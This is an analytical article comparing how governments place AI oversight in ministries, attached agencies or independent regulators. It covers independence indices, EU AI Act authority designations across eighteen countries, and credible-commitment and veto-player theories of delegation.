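# Why countries house AI safety oversight in independent regulators or in ministries

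## What makes a regulator independent and how independence is measured

Governments that make laws on artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide who enforces them. Some leave enforcement to ministry officials, who take orders from a minister. Others give it to a regulator that ministers are not allowed to instruct. Political scientists call this delegation, meaning that elected politicians hand certain decisions to another public body. European governments delegated on a large scale from the 1990s, as they opened electricity and telephone markets to private firms. Most of what researchers know about independent regulators comes from those industries and from finance. Few AI regulators have existed long enough for researchers to study them the same way.

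Oversight of AI includes writing detailed rules, testing models, inspecting firms and imposing penalties, and a country may split these tasks among several bodies. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, every member state needs a market surveillance authority to check AI systems on the market and penalise breaches. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, these authorities can monitor systems remotely, read a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and request corrections. The Act also gives some oversight to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. Articles 91 to 93 let the office request information, conduct evaluations and require measures, according to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026). Some governments also fund AI safety institutes, which test advanced models but usually cannot penalise a company.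 A minister may therefore write a country's rules while a body the minister cannot instruct inspects firms, and a single rating of the country's AI oversight as independent or not would hide that difference.

### From ministry unit to independent regulator

The least independent arrangement is a ministry unit, a department or office inside a ministry that takes the minister's orders. Germany regulated electricity this way in the early 2000s, with no separate authority. An attached agency has its own management, and often its own legal personality, but still answers to a ministry. One example is the German medicines institute BfArM, which is part of the health ministry's portfolio. An independent regulator has legal powers over an industry, and ministers may not direct its decisions or dismiss its heads at will. Italy's electricity and gas authority was a strong example when *Policy credibility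 and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) scored regulators in seven countries from 0 (no independence) to 1. The German ministry got 0.00, BfArM 0.21 and the Italian authority 0.75.

Some bodies are hard to place on this range. The EU's AI Office is part of a directorate of the Commission and has no legal independence, yet its tasks give it some discretion in daily work. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls it a "quasi-agency".

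A body can also become more or less independent without a vote in parliament. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president needs cause to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. By the definition above, the commission stopped being an independent regulator that day. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its protection. In a separate ruling, the Court found that the administration had not let a member of the bank's board argue her case before dismissing her, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal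 Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) traces the exception to the tradition of independent monetary policy.

Explanations of where governments place a regulator often refer to two features of national politics, veto players and polarisation. A veto player is a person, party or chamber that must agree before the law can change, such as a coalition partner or a second chamber that can block a bill. Policy is harder to change when there are many veto players who want different things, and some scholars think this stability can partly substitute for an independent regulator. Polarisation is the distance between what the main political parties or camps want. When it is large, a change of government can reverse policies that new ministers might otherwise leave in place.

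### Scoring a statute

Formal independence means the protection from political direction that a body's statute provides. The best-known index of it for regulators outside central banking comes from Gilardi's work. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, applied it to 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, in fields ranging from telecommunications to food safety. It consists of 21 questions about the law, in five groups: the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each answer earns between 0 and 1. The researcher averages the answers within each group and then averages the five groups:

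index = (head + board + relations + finance and organisation + powers) ÷ 5

The average regulator in the sample scored 0.41 and the highest 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself.

An imaginary national AI authority shows how the arithmetic works. Its statute has some strong protections and some weak ones.

| Group | What the statute provides | Scores | Average |
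|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term; the cabinet appoints; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; no other government post; one renewal; the law requires an independent person | 0.60, 0.25, 0.67, 1.00, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Board | Four-year terms; one minister appoints; no rule on dismissal; other government posts only with permission; unlimited renewals; no requirement of independence | 0.40, 0.00, 0.33, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.21 |
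| Relations with government and parliament | The law declares the authority independent; it sends each an annual report for information; the government can overturn decisions under certain conditions | 1.00, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Finance and organisation | The government pays; both control the budget; the authority sets its own structure; both decide on staff | 0.00, 0.33, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.46 |
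| Powers | The authority shares regulation with the government | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The five averages add up to 2.25, so their mean is 0.45, close to the 0.44 that Gilardi gave the Spanish electricity regulator.

Now suppose that parliament makes the authority the only regulator of AI, which raises its score for powers from 0.25 to 1.00, but also lets the cabinet dismiss its head at will. The first change adds 0.15 to the index and the second subtracts only 0.02, because powers are a group with only one question, while dismissal is one of six questions in the group about the head. The authority ends at 0.58, well above where it started, although the cabinet can now remove its head for an unwelcome decision. Gilardi conceded that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary and chose equal weights as the simplest.

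### Why powers are a separate matter

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object to indices that mix an agency's powers with its independence, and the example shows the problem in numbers. Powers are what an agency can do to an industry, while independence concerns who decides when the agency does it. An AI safety institute that cannot fine anyone might still choose its tests without asking a minister, while a ministry unit might impose heavy fines on the minister's instructions. If an index mixes the two and agencies with high scores produce better results, researchers cannot tell whether independence or powers made the difference.

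Hanretty and Koop tested the objection on survey answers from 175 agencies worldwide, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. A good exam question is one that able students answer correctly more often than weak ones. By the same logic, a legal provision is a good sign of independence if agencies with strong protections elsewhere in their statutes also tend to have it. The model is

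x\*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where θᵢ is the formal independence of agency i, which the researcher cannot observe directly, and x\*ᵢⱼ is that agency's underlying tendency to give a high-independence answer to question j. The term αⱼ captures how demanding the question is, and εᵢⱼ is random error. A set of cut-off points, which the model estimates from the data, turns x\* into the answer that the agency actually gave. The crucial term is βⱼ, which measures how well the question separates more independent agencies from less independent ones.

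β was close to zero for exclusive powers and no better for three other questions: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, and what the agency must report to parliament. Hanretty and Koop dropped all four. The result on appointments is the most surprising, since every index they knew of included them. They suggest that the method of appointment may matter for independence in practice even if it is only weakly related to the rest of the statute. For a researcher who could ask only one question, they recommend asking how long board members serve.

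They also criticise the older index for treating a law that doesn't mention dismissal as a weak law, which is how the imaginary board got its 0.33. In their data, silence was compatible with more independence than an explicit but weak rule. The older index also assumes equal steps between answers, so a second reappointment counts against independence as much as the first. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to answer their survey, so the pattern may not hold in poorer ones. The choice of index matters less for ranking many regulators than this dispute suggests, because the two sets of scores correlate quite strongly. It matters more for a single AI body with unusually broad or narrow powers, because one answer can change its score a lot.

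### Independence on paper and in practice

Actual independence is how far a body decides in practice without direction from politicians or the firms it oversees. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) assess it by factors such as how often staff move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency is in contact with either, and how much outsiders influence its budget. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, as Maggetti (2007) had found in *De facto independence after delegation*. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, appeared freer from politicians in practice than its statute suggested. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong statutory independence but much less freedom in practice.

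Across the 16 regulators compared, each additional 0.10 on the formal index was associated with an additional 0.037 on the scale of actual independence from politicians. Formal scores accounted for only 5% of the variation. The exceptions show that no statute guarantees independence, but 16 cases are too few to determine how much statutes help on average. The standard error of the estimate (0.43) was larger than the estimate (0.37), so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a strong one.

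Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, measured independence by when and how often agencies' chief executives were replaced, a cruder method that they could apply to many more agencies. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 West European countries and calculated two figures for each agency. The first is the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. At the Greek financial markets regulator, this happened after one in five changes of government, when the winners of the 2004 election replaced the entire board. The second is turnover, which is one divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays. An agency scores high on actual independence if both figures are low.

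These signs are indirect, because a chief executive may last for years by pleasing every minister, and another may leave early for a better job. Hanretty and Koop checked the biographies of long-serving chief executives who might have been compliant and found little to suggest that they were. The measure does detect pressure that breaks no law, as when the Portuguese government declined to reappoint the chairman of the competition authority after he quarrelled with ministers over his pursuit of former state companies.

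Formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated in the raw data (0.03). But once Hanretty and Koop controlled for the number of veto players and for the rule of law, as measured by a World Bank index, agencies with stronger statutes were more independent in practice. The effect was modest: an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale where the typical difference between agencies was 0.82. A comparable increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised actual independence by about twice as much. The effect of statutes weakened to just short of the usual thresholds of statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

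A statute probably helps protect a regulator's independence, but less than a country's general habit of obeying its laws. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, find that national politicians in Europe later politicised the independent regulators they had set up. Most AI authorities are too new to have a record of changes of government and departing chief executives, so the statute is the main evidence of their independence for now. Wider scorecards of AI policy are also limited to what is on paper. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, assess what national policies provide but do not estimate whether enforcement works.

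### One body or many

Published counts of AI authorities often conflate whether oversight sits in one body or several with whether ministers can direct those bodies. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) sorts countries into three groups. "Centralized" means a single government authority, "unified" a single independent authority, and "fragmented" several authorities of any sort. These definitions fit the paper's own cases poorly. Italy and Lithuania each planned to divide the main tasks between two bodies, yet Italy counts as centralized and Lithuania as fragmented. The difference is that both Italian agencies were under the government, while one of the two Lithuanian bodies, the communications regulator, was independent.

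Their table also marks each body as government-controlled or independent, so readers can consider the number of bodies separately from their independence. All four combinations appear in the plans of early 2025. Hungary had one body under a minister, and Italy had two under the government. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI, was a single independent body. Luxembourg proposed eight market surveillance authorities, six of which the table marks as independent.

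A more recent count has the opposite gap, since it measures how concentrated powers are but not how independent the bodies holding them are. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies in 30 European jurisdictions and classed 67% of the jurisdictions as "federated", with powers spread over several authorities, and 26.7% as "centralised". The centralised group includes both Spain, whose AI agency is attached to a ministry, and the Netherlands, whose leading body is a data protection authority that ministers may not instruct. It also includes Luxembourg, perhaps because one authority there coordinates the others, although Parisini and Dervishaj had cited it as a prime example of fragmentation.

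The number of authorities that share oversight affects how rules are applied. A company that sells one AI system to hospitals and banks may face two inspectors in one country and one in another, and several authorities may interpret the same rule differently. But the number does not determine whether oversight is independent, because ten offices can all answer to ministers and a single authority can be free from ministerial direction.

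## Where governments have placed AI oversight

In late 2026, the record of where governments have placed AI oversight is still incomplete. The EU's AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had named both, according to a tracker of national plans maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had named neither. Most of the other governments compared here have not passed a general AI law, so they have not had to choose a single enforcer.

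### Eighteen countries compared

The table shows which body leads enforcement of AI law in each country and which body tests advanced models. The last column gives the form of the enforcing body, then that of the testing body. "Proposed" means the arrangement still depended on a bill or draft law in mid-2026. For testing bodies, the table gives the form they had when founded, because a government can often reorganise them without a new law.

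| Country | Leads enforcement of AI law | Tests advanced models | Form (enforcement; testing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency | AISI Deutschland | Attached agency with an independent chamber for some uses; joint project of two ministries |
| France | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control (proposed) | INESIA, the national AI evaluation institute | Ministry unit; network under the prime minister's office and the economy ministry |
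| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | No national body; EU AI Office | Attached agency |
| Spain | AESIA, the AI supervisory agency (final designation proposed) | No national body; EU AI Office | Attached agency |
| Poland | Commission on Development and Safety of AI (proposed) | No national body; EU AI Office | Independent commission with ministry staff |
| Netherlands | Data Protection Authority and Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure, jointly (proposed) | No national body; EU AI Office | Independent regulator and attached agency |
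| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment coordinates 15 bodies; a National AI Office was due to take over in August 2026 | No national body; EU AI Office | Ministry unit, with enforcing bodies of several forms |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | No national body; EU AI Office | Attached agency |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | No national body; EU AI Office | Ministry unit |
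| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | No national body; EU AI Office | Independent regulator |
| United Kingdom | None; existing regulators apply their own laws | AI Security Institute | Mostly independent regulators; ministry unit |
| United States | None; federal agencies and states apply their own laws | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mixed; attached agency |
| Canada | None | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute | None; ministry unit |
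| Japan | None with power to penalise companies; the government issues guidance | Japan AI Safety Institute | Ministry units; attached agency |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Korea AI Safety Institute | Ministry unit; attached agency |
| Brazil | None (general AI bill proposed) | None | None |
| Australia | None; existing regulators apply their own laws | Australian AI Safety Institute | Mixed; ministry unit |
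| India | None | IndiaAI Safety Institute | None; network under the IT ministry |

Six of the ten EU countries have named their lead enforcer in law. Denmark's statute took effect on the day of the deadline and Italy's two months later. Hungary acted by government decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, which a minister can make without a full bill. Lithuania gave the job to its communications regulator. Germany's two chambers approved its law in June and July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), and it took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the deadline.

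Spain has had an AI supervision agency, AESIA, since 2023, but the law that would complete its national oversight arrangements was still a draft in mid-2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the agency's designation as awaiting final adoption. France and the Netherlands also had only drafts. Poland was further along. Its lower house adopted a bill on 11 June 2026 and sent it to the upper house.

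In each country, the lead body shares oversight with other bodies. In Ireland the minister is the contact point for other governments, while existing bodies do the inspecting. The planned National AI Office would coordinate those bodies and supply expertise, but would have no market surveillance powers. In Denmark the data protection authority and the body that administers the courts share market surveillance with the digital agency. Hungary has put a minister in charge of enforcement, but its data protection authority is the body designated to protect fundamental rights under the Act and may demand documents about high-risk AI systems. Poland's bill divides the tasks between bodies of different forms, making the digital minister the notifying authority and a commission the market surveillance authority.

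### Enforcement outside the EU

South Korea is the only one of the eight non-EU countries with a general national AI law that puts enforceable duties on developers. Its science ministry enforces the law. Japan also has a general law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and does not penalise companies, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Japanese expert who said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, a Japanese ministry has some of the power that a regulator elsewhere would need a statute to exercise.

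In the other six countries, any binding rules come from laws about something else. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. In the United Kingdom they found twelve binding provisions, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. None of the twelve provisions puts a duty on the company that built the model. Australia's binding provisions are also confined to particular sectors. For example, a 2024 online safety standard applies to suppliers of internet services. India's only binding instrument is a set of 2026 rules for online intermediaries.

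In Brazil, existing public bodies have regulated some uses of AI without a lead regulator. A general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years. Meanwhile, the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, has made binding rules for the courts' own use of AI, and the electoral court has made rules for synthetic campaign material. Both bodies are independent of ministers, though for reasons unrelated to AI.

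Canada has a voluntary code. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said it carries little weight because major developers have not signed it. The expert also said a general law was unlikely because the government's priority is commercialisation. The United States also has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Federal agencies use their existing powers, and the states supply many of the binding rules for specific uses. The president may now dismiss members of one of these federal agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, at will.

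### Who tests the models

For the ten EU countries, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory*, the Office is also the market surveillance authority for an AI system built on such a model when the same company developed both. A national government can therefore leave the most advanced models to the Commission and still meet its obligations under the Act.

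France and Germany have both set up institutes. According to Invest in Berlin, the country's digital and interior ministries founded the German institute together after a National Security Council decision in June 2026. It has begun as what LawAI calls a virtual institution, using staff and facilities at the federal cybersecurity office and the Bundesnetzagentur. Its permanent legal form is undecided. For now, the Bundesnetzagentur both leads enforcement against companies and helps test models for the government.

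Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* lists comparable institutes in eight more of the eighteen countries: the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Their methods and structures vary much more than their legal powers. Schwab and colleagues studied all the national institutes in the table except the American one and found none with enforcement powers. The British institute runs some of the most extensive tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model adds to what a user could already do. It has no statutory mandate, and it tests models that companies choose to submit. If it finds a dangerous capability, it can publish the finding but cannot make the company change the model.

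The EU's AI Office, which is not legally independent of the Commission, is the only body in the sample that can fine developers as well as evaluate their models.

### What the published counts measure

Several counts of AI authorities appear to contradict each other, mostly because researchers used different rules for counting.

Cabas Arráiz compiled his database of 72 bodies for the ADAPT Centre, a research centre in Ireland. It covers the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. He had a primary source, such as a law or decree, for 60 of the bodies and relied on EU lists and announcements for the other 12. He recorded 41 market surveillance authorities, 30 national coordinating authorities and 28 notifying authorities. Some bodies hold more than one role, so these counts add up to 99 rather than 72.

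In his classification, 20 of the 30 jurisdictions are federated, eight are centralised (Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Spain), and two, Bulgaria and Iceland, have no defined structure yet. A country counts as centralised if it has created or empowered one primary body to bring AI oversight together. This leaves room for judgement because many other bodies can work beside the primary one. Less than three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had recorded no appointed authority in Austria, Belgium or Estonia, so for those three the label probably describes what people expect to happen.

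Jan Króliński used a stricter test in *Building a centralised national AI authority*, an early 2026 policy brief from interface. He counted a country as centralised only if it had a single market surveillance authority, and as dispersed if it had two or more. His data, current to early January 2026, came from the directory that Pliauškaitė edits at the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Of the 19 member states that had designated or proposed authorities, 17 were dispersed, and only Lithuania and Poland were centralised.

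Króliński classifies only Lithuania and Poland as centralised, and neither is among the eight countries that Cabas Arráiz names as centralised. Króliński classifies two of those eight, Germany and Spain, as dispersed.

Both descriptions of Germany are defensible. Under the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for everything the law does not assign to another body, which makes it the primary authority. But BaFin, the financial regulator, oversees AI that banks, insurers and other supervised firms use in their regulated business. Product safety authorities oversee AI in the products they already inspect, and the federal states oversee their own public bodies and much of the media. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes the arrangement as a "hybrid approach". Króliński's figure of two German authorities,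 which predates the law, now looks too low.

Spain similarly has a lead body, its AI supervision agency AESIA, which also represents the country in Europe. But the think tank interface counts seven Spanish bodies with enforcement roles, including the data protection agency and the central bank.

The Dutch entry is harder to defend and may be out of date. Cabas Arráiz treats the data protection authority as the primary body, but the draft law of April 2026 gives market surveillance to ten authorities and has two of them coordinate. Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* calls decentralised supervision a central choice of the draft.

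The number of bodies also depends on how they are counted. In Króliński's data, France planned 14 market surveillance authorities, Ireland and Latvia had 13 each, and Sweden had 11. Those four countries account for 51, more than the 41 that Cabas Arráiz found in all 30 jurisdictions. His database must therefore leave out many of the sectoral bodies that governments have named or plan to name, and the total of 72 is better read as a count of the main ones. Sources differ slightly even on Ireland, which has a law in force. The Future of Life Institute lists 15 authorities there, while Króliński lists 13.

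For *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto (2025) collected official documents, press articles and legal blogs up to 23 July 2025, before the deadline. At that point 21 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. The 14 plans that Pinto could compare tended to give the notifying task to one body and spread market surveillance over several. They relied on existing institutions far more than on new ones, and often gave data protection authorities a share of market surveillance. The sample was limited because the Bulgarian plan came from a minor party, the German one was a draft from before the 2025 election, and France, Hungary and the Netherlands had published too little to be included. Still, the designations of the following year showed the same main tendencies.

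Schwab and colleagues counted something else. They did not start from the authorities that enforce the AI Act, but from 101 laws, guidelines and strategies on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, and recorded every public body that these documents give a role. The search ran from 8 June to 30 July 2026 and produced 144 bodies:

| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Ministries and departments | 53 |
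| Sectoral regulators | 33 |
| Advisory bodies | 21 |
| Data protection authorities | 15 |
| Dedicated AI regulators | 9 |
| Standards bodies | 2 |
| Other | 11 |

Governments created only 31 of the 144 bodies for AI. The other 113, or nearly four in five, already existed when they took on a role in AI. Five of the nine bodies labelled "dedicated AI regulator" are actually testing institutes without enforcement powers, in Australia, Canada, Germany, India and the United Kingdom. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have enforcement powers or would have them: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

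The sample covers nine of the eighteen countries in the table above. It leaves out Spain and Poland, the two that have gone furthest towards a new national AI enforcer, so it probably understates how often governments consider one. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions for variety and warn against generalising from them.

None of these counts measures independence. Cabas Arráiz and Króliński recorded how governments divide the work. Pinto also recorded whether the bodies were new, and Schwab and colleagues recorded their type and powers. A "sectoral regulator" in Schwab and colleagues' study may or may not be free from ministerial instructions. The Future of Life Institute's tracker lists one market surveillance authority each for Hungary and Lithuania, but one is a minister and the other is a regulator that ministers may not instruct. Parisini and Dervishaj did record government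 control, but only for the few countries that had acted by early 2025.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", yet Hungary has named a minister as one. National law determines who can give an authority orders, and the rules can differ within a single agency. In Germany, a three-member chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur handles AI in areas such as policing, migration and the courts, and the statute expressly bars outside instructions to that chamber.

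### The patterns to be explained

Of the eighteen countries, only Lithuania has an independent regulator leading enforcement of a general AI law already in force. None of the eighteen had created a new independent regulator for AI by mid-2026. Poland's bill would create one, a commission, but the digital ministry would supply its staff. The Dutch draft would give an independent authority half of the coordinating role.

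A dislike of new organisations cannot fully explain this, because Spain created AESIA before the AI Act had passed, Ireland planned a new office, and nine of the eighteen governments have founded testing institutes. The governments have avoided creating a new body that has both the power to penalise companies and freedom from ministerial direction. Spain's agency has only the power to penalise, and the testing institutes have neither.

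Existing bodies have taken on most of the enforcement. The clearest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's tracker, which lists a communications regulator as the actual, planned or expected lead authority in eleven of the 27 EU member states. Schwab and colleagues' figure of four in five also supports this, but it is weaker evidence because more than a third of their bodies are ministries, which are usually older than any particular policy they handle.

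National choices are harder to interpret when governments give AI oversight to existing bodies. Lithuania's regulator was independent before it took on AI oversight. The government may have wanted independent oversight of AI, or it may have wanted a body with inspectors and experience and accepted its independence. The same doubt applies wherever a data protection authority or central bank takes on some of this work. Poland is more informative because its government had to decide how much independence to give a new body.

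The placement of testing bodies varies much less. All nine national institutes in the table began inside a ministry, in an agency or research institute that answers to one, or in a network steered by ministries or the prime minister's office. This is true even in countries that otherwise rely heavily on independent regulators. The United Kingdom leaves enforcement of AI rules mostly to regulators that ministers are not allowed to instruct, but tests advanced models in a ministry. Its parliament, parties and courts are the same in both cases, so fixed features of national politics alone cannot explain the difference.

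## The view that independence makes promises credible and that veto players can replace it

Politicians usually delegate to people who share their aims, and keep the power to correct them. A government that sets up an independent regulator gives up much of both advantages. A need for expertise can't explain the choice, because a minister can employ experts without losing the right to overrule them. In the research that *The Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) reviews, the most popular explanation is credible commitment. Ministers give up control of a decision so that people will believe their promises about it, which are now harder to break.

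### Promises that a government will want to break

The argument comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrated it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with a flood plain, an example that Gilardi retells. A government does not want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But people can predict that once houses stand on the plain, the government will pay for defences rather than leave the residents to the next flood. So they build there, and the government pays to protect houses it did not want.

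The government's best choice before the houses exist differs from its best choice afterwards, even if nobody lies. Economists call this time inconsistency. Looking back on the argument after 25 years, Stokey (2003) notes that it holds even in a society of identical households, so the problem doesn't require a conflict between rulers and ruled.

A promise of low inflation has the same weakness. Before an election, a government may want to loosen monetary policy to raise employment. If firms and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. A central bank that gives priority to low inflation and takes no orders from ministers can keep the promise on the government's behalf.

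The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this reasoning to regulation in the 1990s. According to Gilardi's 2002 summary, Majone stressed that elected politicians rarely look beyond the next election and that no parliament can bind its successor. A government also has to persuade foreign investors, because it cannot compel them as it can its own citizens. Majone therefore expected more delegation as economies became more open. He also expected it wherever a policy works only if many people change their behaviour, which includes both food safety and electricity.

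The problem is most severe in industries such as telecommunications, because a company that has laid a cable network cannot take it away if the rules change. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and concluded that companies will not make long-term investments without a credible commitment. However, many different regulatory procedures worked well enough as long as something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions. In some cases the restraint had to be very inflexible rules, and in others only public ownership was feasible. An independent regulator is therefore one of several possible sources of credibility.

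### How veto players could do the same job

Veto players may also make a government's promises credible. If they can block a reversal, investors have less reason to fear one, and the government has less to gain from an independent regulator.

An invented example shows how this works. A firm will gain 30 if a rule lasts and lose 50 if the government reverses it. If p is the probability of reversal, the investment pays on average when

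30(1 − p) − 50p > 0, so p < 30/80 = 37.5%

Suppose each veto player agrees to a reversal with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that all agree is 0.7 with one veto player, 0.49 with two and about 0.34 with three. A regulator that ministers cannot direct works like one more veto player, because a reversal needs its agreement too.

| Veto players | Risk of reversal | Firm's average result | Risk with an independent regulator | Firm's average result |
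|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | −26.0 | 49% | −9.2 |
| 2 | 49% | −9.2 | 34% | +2.6 |
| 3 | 34% | +2.6 | 24% | +10.8 |

The regulator lowers the risk by 21 percentage points in the first country but only by about 10 in the third, where the firm would have invested anyway. In this sense, veto players can replace independence. But the regulator changes the firm's decision only in the country with two veto players. With a single veto player, one ordinary regulator is not enough to make the firm invest, and the government would have to add some other protection for the rule.

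The example depends on veto players deciding independently. Two coalition partners who always want the same thing would leave the risk at 70%, so researchers look at how far apart veto players' preferences are as well as how many veto players there are. The example also depends on the government being unable to abolish the regulator or take away its independence. Research on central banks has concentrated on the possibility that governments can do so.

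### Tests on European regulators

In 2002 Gilardi published what he believed was the first systematic test of the credibility argument for regulators, covering 33 bodies in electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and medicines across seven countries. He reported standardised coefficients, meaning the number of standard deviations by which independence changes, on average, with a change of one standard deviation in another variable. The coefficients were 0.40 for recent market opening and −0.34 for veto players, both in the expected direction. The coefficient for economic openness was close to zero (0.03), contrary to Majone's expectation. When Gilardi replaced market opening with the broader category of economic regulation, the coefficient rose to 0.58, and the model explained about 40% of the variation in independence instead of about 20%.

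If veto players replace independence as a source of credibility, they should do so mostly in economic regulation, where investors need reassurance. Gilardi tested this with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one variable depend on another. He interpreted the coefficient of 0.29 as support for the theory. However, a positive coefficient is usually interpreted to mean that economic regulation was associated with a larger gain in independence where there were more veto players, while the theory predicts a smaller gain.

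The scores of individual regulators support the same conclusion. Coalitions usually govern Italy, while a single party usually governs the United Kingdom. Italy's electricity and telecommunications regulators scored 0.75 and 0.71, close to their British counterparts' 0.64 and 0.74. The countries differed in food safety and medicines, which Italy left to ministries (0.00 for both) and the United Kingdom gave to agencies that scored 0.41 and 0.70. More veto players may therefore have been associated with less independence mainly in the fields where investors had least at stake, which a theory about reassuring investors does not explain well.

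Gilardi's larger 2005 study, which covered seven sectors, again found that independence differed clearly by sector. Regulators of electricity and telecommunications scored 0.32 higher on the independence index than regulators of food, medicines and the environment, and regulators of finance and competition scored 0.22 higher. Each additional point on a combined measure of veto players was associated with 0.06 less independence, with a standard error of 0.03. That measure ranged from about −1.5 to 1.8, so the country with the most veto players would be expected to score about 0.2 lower than the country with the fewest. A second model, which allowed for the many scores of exactly zero, gave a slightly larger effect (0.08).

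A third model separated the decision whether to create a regulator outside the ministry from the decision how independent to make it. The number of veto players was related only to the first decision. Gilardi did not trust this model much, because it works poorly when the same variables explain both decisions. If the result is right, countries with many veto players more often leave regulation in a ministry, but the regulators they do create are no less independent than those elsewhere.

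Some cases do not fit the credibility argument. The Swedish medicines regulator scored 0.69 for independence and the Spanish electricity regulator 0.44, although electricity investors have far more to fear from a broken promise. Gilardi suggests that governments may sometimes delegate to shift the blame for failures.

Comparing authorities within a single country keeps legal traditions roughly constant while governments change. Elgie and McMenamin (2004), in *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity*, scored the independence of 33 French authorities, from the telecommunications regulator to a cinema ombudsman, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also recorded how many veto players, from one to five, were in the government that created each authority. Regulators of markets that France had opened or privatised were much more independent than other authorities. Converted back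 to the original scale, the estimates imply a score of about 0.65 for a market regulator and 0.41 for another authority, if neither has board seats reserved for experts. Authorities with more of these seats, which Elgie and McMenamin treat as a sign of complex policy, also tended to be more independent, but this result was only weakly significant.

Veto players made no detectable difference to the independence of French authorities (coefficient −0.005, standard error 0.101). Elgie and McMenamin suspect that politicians do not weigh such considerations when they set up bodies that voters never hear about. *Le Monde* published an average of 209 words a month in articles with the broadcasting regulator's name in the headline, compared with an average of 4.4 for 31 of the other authorities. If AI oversight attracts more public attention than most of these bodies did, the French result may be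 a poor guide to it.

### When firms can coordinate among themselves

The credibility argument concerns the government's side of the promise. Guardiancich and Guidi (2014), in *The formal independence of regulatory agencies and Varieties of Capitalism*, also considered the firms' side. They compared Gilardi's independence scores for 102 regulators in 16 countries with how closely employers and unions coordinate wages, which they used as a sign of how well firms act together.

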